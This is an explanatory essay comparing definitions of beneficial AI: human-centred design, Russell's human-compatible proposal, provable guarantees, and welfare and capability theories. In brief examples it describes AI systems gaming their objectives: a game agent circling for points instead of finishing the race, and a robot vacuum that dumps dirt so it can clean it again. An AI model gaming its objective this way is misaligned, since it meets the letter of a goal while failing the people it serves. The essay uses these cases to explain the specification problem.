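# Competing definitions of beneficial AI: human-centred, human-compatible and provably beneficial systems

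## What "beneficial AI" means and where the three labels come from

Beneficial AI is artificial intelligence that does good to people or the world they live in. The phrase names an aim that researchers pursue through very different work. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) counts four strands of technical research as part of the field: transparency, explainability, cooperation and alignment. Alignment is the attempt to build systems that are motivated to help a person achieve that person's goals.

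Three narrower labels are used alongside "beneficial AI". Human-centred AI is designed around people's needs, abilities and control, so that it strengthens people instead of displacing them. Human-compatible AI is a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, for machines whose only objective is to realise human preferences, which the machines are not given at the start. Provably beneficial AI is AI for which someone claims a mathematical result, about either an idealised design or a particular built system.

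Almost nobody opposes beneficial AI, because anyone can support it without saying what counts as beneficial.

### A word in many guidelines and few definitions

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 sets of principles and guidelines for AI from companies, governments, professional bodies and others, and counted the ethical ideas in them. Beneficence, the ethicists' word for promoting good, appeared in 41. That count is broad because it includes documents that mentioned benefits, well-being, peace or the common good. Few documents defined the good they had in mind, and those that did named things as different as sharper human senses, happiness, new economic opportunities and general prosperity. The documents differed as much about who should benefit. Companies tended to write about their customers, while other issuers wrote about humanity or "as many people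 as possible", and one included "all sentient creatures".

References to avoiding harm were 1.5 times as common as references to doing good. Jobin and colleagues attribute this partly to negativity bias, the habit of giving bad things more weight than good ones. Harm may also be easier to write down, since a committee can list discrimination, breaches of privacy and bodily injury without agreeing on what makes a life better. The sample also leans towards rich countries. The United States and Britain issued more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country issued one of its own.

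Later surveys mostly support the finding, though they divide the principles differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Worldwide AI Ethics*, a review of 200 guidelines, identified 17 principles. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), which compares several reviews, lists six principles on which those 200 guidelines converge. Beneficence is not among them, but it is one of eight principles in a review of 93 documents. The larger review also combines beneficence and the avoidance of harm into a single principle. *Ethics Testing* (2026) uses that combined principle as a basis for testing generative AI and interprets it as "Do no harm". Its criteria come from a taxonomy of harmful content, such as doxing (publishing someone's private details), so a chatbot could pass without ever helping anyone.

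Recent authors who define beneficence tend to define it very broadly. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) includes the well-being of individuals and communities, stronger human capabilities, fairness, equity and help with society's problems. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a study of the documents in which developers describe their models, also treats fairness as part of beneficence. Jobin and colleagues had counted fairness under a separate principle, which they found in 68 of their 84 documents. Apart from fairness and the environment, beneficence in *Model Cards Revisited* consists of the duty to have a good effect on society's well-being, a topic that guidelines rarely discuss, according to the same study.

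### How the labels arose

Much of the current vocabulary goes back to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, presented it on 11 January 2015 as a call to make AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The letter observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and asked for work on the benefit to society. Russell signed, as did Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Stephen Hawking; the institute now counts 11,251 signatures. The letter's only definition of beneficial AI is the clause "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which leaves open who "we" are and assumes that what we want is good for us.

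A companion paper of the same title by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gives examples of such research, including forecasting which jobs machines will take over and working out who pays when a self-driving car kills somebody. In the technical part, they ask how engineers can prove that a system meets its formal requirements and know that those requirements were the right ones, how to keep intruders from manipulating the system, and how people can still control it once it is running.

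The second and third labels, "human-compatible" and "provably beneficial", share an origin. In August 2016 Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described its focus as value alignment, which meant training systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on what programmers first wrote down. Russell said that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster", as quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*. In *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell stated the centre's purpose as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", and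 CHAI still gives that as its mission. CHAI adds that the meaning of "beneficial" depends on properties of humans, so the work needs social science as well as computer science.

Stanford University launched an institute for "human-centred" AI in March 2019, led by the philosopher John Etchemendy and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Adams reports in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that its mission was to advance AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition", and that the first projects it supported included work on refugee resettlement and hospital intensive care. Digital Watch's *Stanford University launches Institute for Human-Centered AI* lists three founding principles: people must study and forecast AI's impact on humanity and guide its development accordingly; AI should augment human capabilities,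 not replace humans; and AI must become as subtle as human intelligence. Neither account mentions proofs or guarantees.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) returned to the idea of guarantees, but for "safe" rather than "beneficial" AI. It defined a family of approaches that combine a mathematical model of the world, a statement of acceptable effects and a verifier to give a quantitative safety guarantee. Safety is a narrower claim than benefit, because a system guaranteed not to cause certain harms may still do no good. Jobin and colleagues found the same emphasis on avoiding harm over doing good in the guidelines.

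### Four questions for any definition

Defining beneficial AI means specifying who should benefit, what counts as a benefit, who judges whether the benefit has occurred, and what evidence is enough.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the possibility that developers should consider everyone a system affects, not only its users. These groups' interests can conflict. For example, a platform that shows users whatever keeps them clicking may satisfy each user while spreading misinformation through society. When several people's interests or preferences matter, someone has to combine them into one decision, a step that philosophers and economists call aggregation.

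Defining benefit first requires choosing between welfare and preference. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A preference is a ranking of one option over another. People reveal preferences in their choices and state them in words. Theorists also discuss idealised preferences, which are the ones a person would have if informed and reflective. Welfare and preference often agree, because people tend to want what is good for them, but they can differ, as when someone chooses to click on a link and is worse off for it.

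A training method can determine, without anyone noticing, who judges what is beneficial. In the common form of learning from human feedback, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model towards outputs that the second one scores highly. The judges are the raters and the company that instructs them. They judge how an answer strikes them when they read it, and the training does not take into account whether the advice helped anybody a month later unless somebody collects that information.

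Standards of evidence vary widely. Under one of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read, customer demand could prove that a system is beneficial. A mathematical proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the behaviour or effects a system must have or avoid. In the general form that Russell and colleagues give, the proof shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. Even when the theorem is true, the system can be harmful, either because the real world violates $\phi$ or because $\psi$ was the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up, which satisfies $\psi$, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. They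 add that nobody can straightforwardly prove that $\psi$ leads to a beneficial system, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition for the proof to use.

In their usual forms the three labels answer the four questions roughly as follows.

| | Human-centred AI | Human-compatible AI | Provably beneficial AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit? | Users and others whom the system affects; in the broadest statements, humanity | The people whose preferences the machine serves | Whoever the specification protects |
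| What counts as a benefit? | Greater ability and control, and a better human condition | The realisation of people's preferences | Behaviour that meets the specification |
| Who judges? | Users, designers and those who study the effects | The people themselves, through their choices and other behaviour | Whoever writes the specification; ideally the public, through collective deliberation |
| What evidence is enough? | Studies of how people fare with the system | Theorems about idealised models, and success in learning preferences | A proof or a numerical bound on risk, relative to a model of the world |

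The three labels describe different kinds of things, so they are not rivals. "Provably" refers to a standard of evidence and does not specify what counts as good. The human-compatible proposal uses preferences as its measure of the good. "Human-centred" refers both to an aim, that people should end up stronger, and to a design method in which developers work from the needs of users. A team could follow the method faithfully and still miss the aim. An engineer could seek a proof about a human-centred device, or build a preference-learning machine without any proof.

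The institutions have never kept the labels separate either. In a single sentence, CHAI (2022) described provably beneficial systems over which humans can retain control even as those systems approach or exceed human-level decision-making. Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, both signed the 2015 letter, joined Stanford's institute as distinguished fellows, and co-authored the guaranteed safe AI paper. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute, where the phrase "robust and beneficial" began, published a Pro-Human AI Declaration in favour of AI that "amplifies human potential", which is almost exactly the wording used for human-centred AI.

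### Gabriel's list of targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, draws finer distinctions by asking what an AI system should align with, mainly in the simple case of one person and one machine. He considers instructions, intentions, preferences (in two versions), interests and values in turn, and each target fixes some fault in the one before. Suppose a man who is trying to give up betting tells his assistant to put £50 on a horse.

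A system that follows instructions places the man's bet exactly as he worded it. Such literal obedience can give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Gabriel gives the modern example of an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It scored highly by going round in circles and never finished the race. A system that follows expressed intentions works out what the man meant, including which race and what sort of bet. This is much harder, since it may require a full model of human language and culture, and it offers no protection when the intention itself is foolish or cruel.

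The next candidate is revealed preferences, where the assistant does what the man's behaviour shows he prefers. If he bets every Saturday, it might place the bet before he asks. Behavioural data are easy to collect, and economists have long studied the method. But many different goals can fit the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour provides little information about rare situations such as emergencies. Gabriel also objects on moral grounds that people prefer things that harm them, that they have preferences about how others should live, and that people who have had very little learn to want less.

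Gabriel then considers informed preferences, which are what the man would want if he were rational and knew the facts. Using them corrects any mistake about the odds, but somebody must supply the correction. Also, on David Hume's view of reason, a fully informed person can still pursue any goal, including his own ruin.

A system that serves interests does what is objectively best for the man, judged by goods such as health, security and social relationships, so it would probably refuse the bet. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about which aims are rational. He still finds interests insufficient because an act can be in someone's interest and still be wrong, and he gives stealing as an example. Refusing the bet also raises the worry of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good.

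The remaining target is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as judged by the individual or society. An assistant that followed John Stuart Mill's principle that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else might place a bet the man can afford, but decline to stake the money his children need for rent. Gabriel prefers this target because principles can combine a person's directions with limits on them, and can also cover justice, animals and people not yet born. He acknowledges two difficulties, which are deciding which values to use and who has the right to choose them. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines.

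The list is still in use. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, restates it in a table and also settles on values as the main goal. In practice, however, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reports that existing efforts to align language models still rely heavily on human preferences, despite an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

The three labels do not match the targets on Gabriel's list one-to-one. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Russell among those who would align machines with preferences. Human-centred AI draws on both intentions, because people are meant to stay in control, and interests, because their lives are meant to improve. These can conflict, as in the example of the man with his £50. A specification could in principle express any of Gabriel's targets, so a proof does not by itself favour any of them.

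## Human-centred AI: people in control and strengthened by the system

People who call their work human-centred usually hold that AI is beneficial when it makes people more capable, respects their rights and leaves them in charge. Much of this view's appeal is that it assumes little about the good life. Someone who gets better at writing or farming can use the ability for their own ends, so designers do not have to decide what those ends should be. Rights protect people whom a tool might harm while it helps someone else. Control lets people correct the machine when it goes wrong, including when its designers misjudged what people needed. In *Human-Centered Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Stumpf, Aroyo and colleagues (2023) describe the common aim as AI that benefits humanity, is grounded in human rights and ethics, and does less harm.

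The best-known advocate is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studies how people use computers. In *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) says the goal is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". In that essay, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls debating Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab in early 1997. Maes wanted software agents that would take the initiative based on a user's interests, while Shneiderman wanted software that its users understood and controlled.

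### Control and automation as separate axes

Engineers had usually treated human control and automation as opposite ends of one scale. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of automation. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Car engineers rate self-driving cars on a six-level scale with the same trade-off.

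Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, instead uses one axis for how much the machine does by itself and another for how much control a person has over what happens. A device can be high or low on either axis. The table gives an existing device for each combination, along with his four designs for devices that give hospital patients pain relief.

| Human control | Automation | Existing device | Design for pain relief |
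|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip bag delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| Low | High | Airbag | A machine picks doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High | Low | Bicycle | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, within fixed limits |
| High | High | Phone camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and explains the limits |

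A phone camera can combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. The phone sets the aperture and focus and compensates for a shaking hand. The photographer previews the picture, chooses when to take it, and can touch the screen to move the focus from a bush to the person standing behind it.

Shneiderman does not want every device to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide, and people ride bicycles partly for the pleasure of doing it themselves. He also warns against too much of either. His example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control software in the Boeing 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Its designers believed it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes, so aircraft have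 interlocks that keep pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear gauge shows that the plane is on the ground. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a recent restatement of the framework, treats the right mix as dependent on context, including whether a task needs quick automatic action and how much human learning matters.

The camera can score high on both axes because the person and the machine decide different things. For any single decision, however, more control for one still means less for the other. Pumps with a trigger typically have a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes after each dose to prevent an overdose. A patient who squeezes the trigger during the lockout either gets more morphine or does not, and Shneiderman would have the pump withhold the drug and explain why. That is sensible, but it means that "high human control" excludes some choices the patient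 may want to make, and that a doctor or manufacturer has set the limit. A designer still has to specify who controls what, because the two axes do not determine this. Shneiderman acknowledges that the field lacks objective measures of control and autonomy, so placing a device on the chart is a matter of judgement. His examples illustrate the framework but do not test whether more human control gives better results.

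Besides user control, he wants systems to be reliable, safe and trustworthy. Reliability requires sound engineering, such as audit trails and tests for bias. Safety requires managers who invite reports of problems and publish failures. A hospital that bought an excellent pump but punished nurses for reporting faults would fail on safety. Trustworthiness requires independent bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers.

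Human-centred AI researchers disagree about how much of the work the machine may share. Shneiderman rejects describing computers as teammates or partners and thinks they should support human activity. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, expects AI systems to become collaborators that can start actions themselves, provided that people keep the leading role and make the final decision.

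### Definitions from two reviews and from the EU

Other researchers use Shneiderman's definition most, but it has many rivals. For *Defining Human-Centered AI* (2023), Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou searched the academic database Scopus in July 2022 for work with "human-centred AI" or a variant in its title, abstract or keywords. They found 215 items and kept 109 after reading the abstracts and then the full texts. About two-thirds of these gave no definition, and the paper tabulates the nine most used definitions from the rest. Most of the nine concern strengthening people or serving their needs, but one, by Xu, also calls for technology that is more like human intelligence, which a system could achieve while still making people redundant.

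Capel and Brereton (2023) presented a similar review at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They gathered peer-reviewed work that explicitly mentioned human-centred AI, human-centred machine learning or a variation, and sorted it into research areas. *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists these areas as explainable AI, human-centred ways to design and evaluate AI, people teaming with AI, and ethical AI. Both reviews ended with a new definition. Both also selected papers by label, so they would miss work with the same aims under another name, a limitation that Schmager and colleagues mention.

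The European Union uses the term "human-centric", which a group of experts advising the European Commission defined in ethics guidelines in 2019. The definition is a statement of policy, not a summary of research. The approach became the basis for the EU's AI Act, whose legal duties include human oversight.

| | Capel and Brereton | Schmager and colleagues | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people gain | Users whom the system empowers and enables | Greater capabilities, and the well-being of individuals and society | Welfare and freedom, in the service of the common good |
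| What restrains the system | Openness about its values, biases, limits and data, and users' ability to contest it | Human control, with ethical and legal conditions | Fundamental rights and human dignity |
| How to achieve it | By revealing how the system and its data work | By applying human-centred design | By keeping human values central from development to monitoring |

All three definitions make people the purpose of the technology and attach an ethical condition to the benefit, but they differ over which condition is essential. A benefits office might use software that decides claims accurately, explains each decision and lets claimants appeal, but leaves the clerks with nothing to do. This could meet Capel and Brereton's definition if the claimants count as the users. It would be harder to reconcile with the definition from Schmager and colleagues, who want AI to augment people's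 capabilities and keep people in control. Whether it met the EU definition would depend on whether the arrangement respects rights and serves the common good. The EU wording also gives human beings a "unique and inalienable moral status", which leaves animals out.

Chen and colleagues think Capel and Brereton left something out, and they propose a definition with three levels: a system should align with human values, then take in what the user intends, and then augment the user's abilities. They added the middle level because people cannot control what a generative model produces unless they can express what they want. Human values come before the user's intentions because some users intend harm, such as those who want help fabricating news.

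### How a team designs a human-centred system

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Lab (HCIL), describes the approach as combining AI algorithms with user experience design methods. Encyclopedia.pub lists those methods as observation, interviews, discussions with stakeholders, usability tests, repeated refinement and continued evaluation in use. Shneiderman's pump is a convenient example, although the measurements below are illustrative and do not come from a trial.

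The team begins by identifying its users and everyone else the system affects. For generative AI, Chen and colleagues name six groups: people whose data trains the model, people who label and moderate the data, developers of the model, developers who build on it, end users, and anyone who feels the consequences, such as a teacher who has to grade AI-written essays. Chen and colleagues concentrate on end users and people who own the data. For the pump, the list would include patients, nurses, doctors, pharmacists and the technicians who maintain it. At this step the team can measure coverage, meaning how many people from each group it has consulted and which groups it has left out.

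Next, the team studies how people do the work now. Designers watch nurses on a ward, interview patients and often write "personas", profiles of typical users. They should also take baseline measurements, such as how much pain patients report, how long they wait for relief and how often somebody gives a wrong dose, because without these nobody can later show that the pump made anyone better off.

Prototypes come next, usually starting with sketches because they are easy to discard. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* (2025), a review of the field, describes a tool that predicts which heart-failure patients risk returning to hospital. Its developers took advice from stakeholders and moved from rough sketches to a detailed prototype for usability testing. At this stage a team can check the design against rules such as Shneiderman's, which require reversible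 actions, feedback after every action, and a report when a task is complete. It can also measure the model's accuracy separately from the quality of the interface.

In testing, intended users try the prototype while the team records how many complete a task without help, how long they take and what mistakes they make. A patient might have to request a dose and then work out why the pump has blocked another. The team should also compare error rates across groups of patients, since a good average can hide bad results for older people. Many researchers also measure trust, but that figure is hard to interpret by itself because, as Shneiderman points out, people can trust a system that is not trustworthy.

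The design must also give people ways to contest and override what the machine does. Research Features describes interfaces that help users understand a decision and offer recourse if they want to challenge it. A team can measure how many users know they may object, how long an override takes and how often a challenge succeeds. MCAS would have failed on the first measure, because pilots did not know the system existed. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026), which applies Shneiderman's framework to schoolteachers, includes refusing to use the system at all among the forms of control.

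Monitoring continues for as long as people use the system. Shneiderman's pump reports to a hospital control centre, where staff watch hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review the records. They also count failures and near misses, which designers use to improve the next model. Shneiderman warns that, over time, people lose skills they may need when the automation fails and find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have to act. A team could check for both problems by giving staff occasional drills without the machine.

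There is little evidence about how well this process works for AI in particular. *Framing the Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Concepts and Methods* covers three research databases from January 2018 to October 2023. Of 1,035 records, 14 studies met the criteria, and only eight of those described a design method. Six studies listed trustworthiness, the most common design principle, and three listed users' needs. No study allowed a comparison between techniques, so the review cannot show whether the full process produces a better system than a shorter one.

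### Does the term exclude anything?

Critics complain that any company can call its product human-centred. The same review describes current principles and guidelines as often vague and difficult to implement. A longer review by Schmager's team in 2025 found that the purposes given in the literature included automation and AI autonomy as well as augmentation. The label rules out very little if it covers both software that helps a clerk and software that does the clerk's job.

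A practitioner can reply by publishing criteria that a product could fail. The criteria for the pump might require that nine in ten patients can request a dose without help, that every refusal comes with a reason, that a nurse can stop the pump within ten seconds, and that patients report less pain than under the existing treatment. The fully automatic pump would fail the first criterion because its patients cannot request a dose.

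This reply works for one product at a time. Another hospital could choose weaker criteria and also call its pump human-centred, and no general rule would settle the dispute. Even a requirement as basic as an override does not apply to every product, since Shneiderman accepts airbags, which would fail it. So the criteria must vary with the task, and a buyer learns little from the label until the maker says which criteria it used.

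### Guest's three relationships

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, thinks the term "human-centred AI" has a deeper problem than vagueness (*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, 2025). She defines AI as any relationship in which a machine or algorithm appears to take over some human cognitive labour, however small. On this definition an abacus counts as AI, and so does an alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-upper", a person who went round waking workers. All AI then involves human thinking, so calling some of it human-centred does not distinguish it from the rest. Guest would ask how the relationship affects the people in it, and she gives three answers.

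Enhancement is beneficial, and people typically gain a skill from it. Guest's example is the abacus, because people who learn to use one get better at mental arithmetic. Replacement is neutral and leaves skills as they were, as when an adult who can already add uses a calculator. Displacement is harmful, and it tends to hide the labour of others. People lose a skill or never acquire it, as when a child uses a calculator before learning to add. Guest also classes the electronic computer as displacement, because it took over from the people, many of them women, who did calculations for a living. At NASA, Katherine Johnson calculated spacecraft trajectories and was later asked to check the computer's.

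These labels describe how a device is used, which makes them more informative here than Shneiderman's axes. A calculator has the same controls and the same automation whether a child or an accountant uses it, but it affects their arithmetic differently. The labels can be hard to apply, though. Guest lists the adult's calculator as replacement in her table but at one point in the text calls it likely enhancement, and she allows that the types can overlap.

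Guest is much firmer about recent systems. She classes language models that write essays, image generators and chatbots that offer companionship as displacement. Users contribute little beyond a prompt, cannot be sure that the result is what they wanted, and do not see the badly paid workers who refine the output. Guest bases this verdict on analysis and other people's research, not on her own experiment, and it fits awkwardly with what she says about calculators. If a calculator harms a child who cannot add but not an adult who can, a writing tool might also affect a pupil and an experienced author differently. She could answer that a sum, unlike an essay, has one correct result that anyone can check. That difference is real, but it matters less where the user can inspect and steer the output. For example, Chen and colleagues describe a programming assistant that works inside the programmer's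 usual editor and lets the programmer choose whether it completes one line or several.

A practitioner can take up Guest's question by testing people's skill before they start using the tool, testing them again without it some months later, and comparing them with similar people who never had it. The practitioner can also find out who labels the data and what those workers are paid. The skill tests are stricter than asking whether a tool improves performance, because people can do better with a tool while getting worse without it. But they don't show which skills are worth keeping. Guest suggests that calculators may have weakened people's long division, and that society tolerates the loss.

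### Ryan on humans, progress and control

Mark Ryan (2024) used Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things* to examine the underlying assumptions in 20 texts by human-centred AI writers. In that book, the French philosopher argued that "man", as both the investigator and the object of knowledge, is a fairly recent idea that may not last.

Ryan finds the idea of the human in human-centred AI unstable. Many of the texts advocate merging human and machine intelligence while also using the human as the standard for judging AI. If the merger changes what people are like, the standard changes with them, and people who refuse to merge may come to seem inferior. He also doubts that AI research currently neglects humans, since nobody calls their own work machine-centred. Shneiderman has called for a "second Copernican revolution" to put people at the centre of AI, but Ryan notes that Copernicus is usually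 remembered for removing humanity from the centre of the universe.

Human-centred writers also tend to present AI as the next step in a continuous advance, and some say that opting out is not realistic. Following Foucault, Ryan replies that history has breaks and reversals, and he suggests looking at technologies that societies have banned or restricted. He also questions whether more human control would reduce harmful bias. People have biases of their own, so a person who overrides a machine may correct an unfair decision or introduce one.

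Specific criteria answer much of this criticism. The designers of a pump can replace a manifesto's "the human" with "adults recovering from surgery in this hospital" without a theory of human nature. They can drop the claim about progress and compare the pump with existing care, including the option of building nothing. Schmager and colleagues' definition allows for that option by having developers consider whether the AI system is necessary. The designers can also replace the claim about bias with a measurement of how often each group of patients gets a wrong dose when staff can override the pump and when they cannot.

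The question of who sets the criteria is harder to answer this way. *Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) draws on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who saw human life as essentially political, and argues that the field should take this into account. Patients and nurses can help design every part of a pump and still have no say in whether the hospital buys it to employ fewer nurses.

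## Benefit as human welfare and flourishing

Human-centred designers try to give people more ability and control, and mostly leave them to decide how to use it. Other researchers consider AI beneficial when it makes people's lives go better, whether or not those people asked for what it did. For example, a reminder to see a doctor can benefit a man even if he finds it irritating.

A team trying to improve welfare needs some idea of what makes a life better. Many researchers prefer the broader term "flourishing", which covers health, meaning, character and relationships as well as satisfaction.

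### Three theories of welfare

Parfit (1984) sorts theories of well-being into three kinds in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils the person's desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division "now-standard" but argues against it.

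An example shows how they differ. Suppose that Ana, a retired woman who lives alone, enjoys cheerful letters that she believes are from an old friend. An AI system is writing them, and she never finds out.

A hedonist has to count this as a benefit if nothing else changes, because hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection uses a much larger version of the example of Ana's letters. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they thought most valuable or enjoyable for the rest of their lives. A person on the machine might seem to write a great novel and would never know it was an illusion. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, "We want to do certain things". If he is right, welfare depends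 on more than how a life feels from the inside.

Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure from reading or playing games when they are absorbed in the activity than when they are trying to maximise their pleasure. People who believe such activities are valuable for their own sake will therefore probably end up happier, so reluctance to plug into the experience machine may be a useful habit of mind rather than evidence about welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after only a brief discussion of the thought experiment.

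On a desire theory, the letters make Ana's life worse if she wants real letters from a real friend, even though she never learns the truth. Parfit limits the theory to desires about one's own life. Without this limit, if you once met a sick stranger and hoped for a cure, the stranger's recovery years later would make your life better even if you never heard about it.

The desire theory complicates any comparison between definitions of beneficial AI. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a system that satisfies people's preferences also improves their welfare, so its designers need not choose between the two aims. The aims differ only under hedonism, list theories, and desire theories that exclude some desires.

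Parfit gives a reason not to count every desire towards welfare. In his example, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy at once and which gives you neither pleasure nor pain. If welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, the drug benefits you greatly, because years of strong, satisfied desires outweigh your milder wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds that implausible and thinks a better version of the theory counts only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. An app that gives people an urge to check it each morning, and then satisfies the urge, works in much the same way as the drug. Its maker could claim to benefit users if welfare is the sum of fulfilled desires, but not if only global preferences count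 and users would rather not have the habit.

Parfit doubts that counting only informed preferences would rule out every bizarre choice. He borrows John Rawls's example of a man who knows he could do important mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. Anyone who thinks this man is missing out has moved towards an objective list. Parfit suggests that the goods on such a list include knowledge, rational activity, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and that the bad things include being manipulated, deceived or deprived of liberty. A list theorist would say that the letters are bad for Ana because deception is bad for people, which is why people want to avoid it, whereas a desire theorist would say that deception is bad for her because she does not want it.

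The usual complaint about objective list theories is that the lists are arbitrary. It is not obvious, for example, why knowledge should be on the list and fame should not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that philosophers can settle the contents only by reflective judgement, or intuition, but replies that hedonists and desire theorists have nothing else to rely on either. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, justify every item on the ground that it perfects human nature, though people can still disagree about what human nature includes.

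Lists also seem elitist when they include goods that a person neither wants nor enjoys. Parfit ends with a composite view that avoids this problem, in which knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty are good for a person only when the person also strongly wants them, and pleasure taken in many other things has no value. This would be a demanding target for an AI developer, because neither the pleasant fake letters nor a course of Italian lessons that bored Ana would count as a benefit.

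### What a person is free to do and be

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which starts from what people are actually able to do and be. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turns this approach into a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone.

In their model, a person has resources $x$ and personal characteristics $c$, and lives under social conditions $s$. The person chooses a pattern of use $f$, which turns these into functionings $b = f(x; s, c)$, the things she does and the ways she lives. To read a library book, for example, Ana needs a library, the ability to read, and a road or bus to get there. The model then uses three sets of possible lives.

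| Set | What it contains |
|---|---|
| $Q$ | Every combination of functionings that the person can reach |
| $Q^*$ | The combinations in $Q$ that keep her at or above a minimum level of every basic capability |
| $M$ | The combinations in $Q$ that no other available combination beats on her own considered values |

London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of ten as the basic capabilities, which include bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people, and play. They score options separately on each of a person's goals in life, according to her considered values. One option beats another only if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. They avoid a single overall score because it would assume that any part of a life can be traded for any other. They also distinguish a person's considered values from her passing preferences, such as a sudden urge she has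 not thought through.

Suppose Ana has two goals, seeing her friends and writing her memoirs, each scored out of ten and listed in that order. She is becoming forgetful, so planning and shopping for a dinner takes her most of a day. If she cooks for her friends, she gets (6, 2). If she lives on ready meals and writes, she gets (2, 6). If she lives on ready meals and watches television, she gets (2, 2). Each of the first two options scores higher than television on one goal and the same on the other, so $M$ contains only those two.

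Now her family gives her an assistant that plans meals and keeps the shopping list. It saves her an afternoon, which raises cooking for friends to (6, 4) and leaves the writing option unchanged. Each of her old best options now has a replacement that is at least as good, and one replacement is strictly better. London and Heidari would call this a meaningful benefit. A smart speaker that plays music in the evening is a weak benefit, because it improves only the television option, and only by the standard of her passing preferences, so $M$ doesn't change.

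A different product takes over her kitchen completely. It saves so much time that writing rises to (2, 8), but she can no longer cook for anybody. In this model, the product wrongs her because nothing she can now do is at least as good as (6, 2) on both goals, even though the summed score of her best option rises from 8 to 10. London and Heidari require every permissible interaction to leave an equal or better replacement for each option in $M$ and at least one option in $Q^*$, so the person always has some way to live above the basic minimum.

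A system can also confer a meaningful benefit by improving $Q^*$. London and Heidari consider this benefit most significant when the system lifts people above a minimum they could not reach before, as a rescue system might after an earthquake. Their formula excludes some of these cases because it requires a better replacement for at least one option already in $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ is empty for someone who has no way of living above every minimum. Counting any change from an empty set to a non-empty one as an improvement would fix this.

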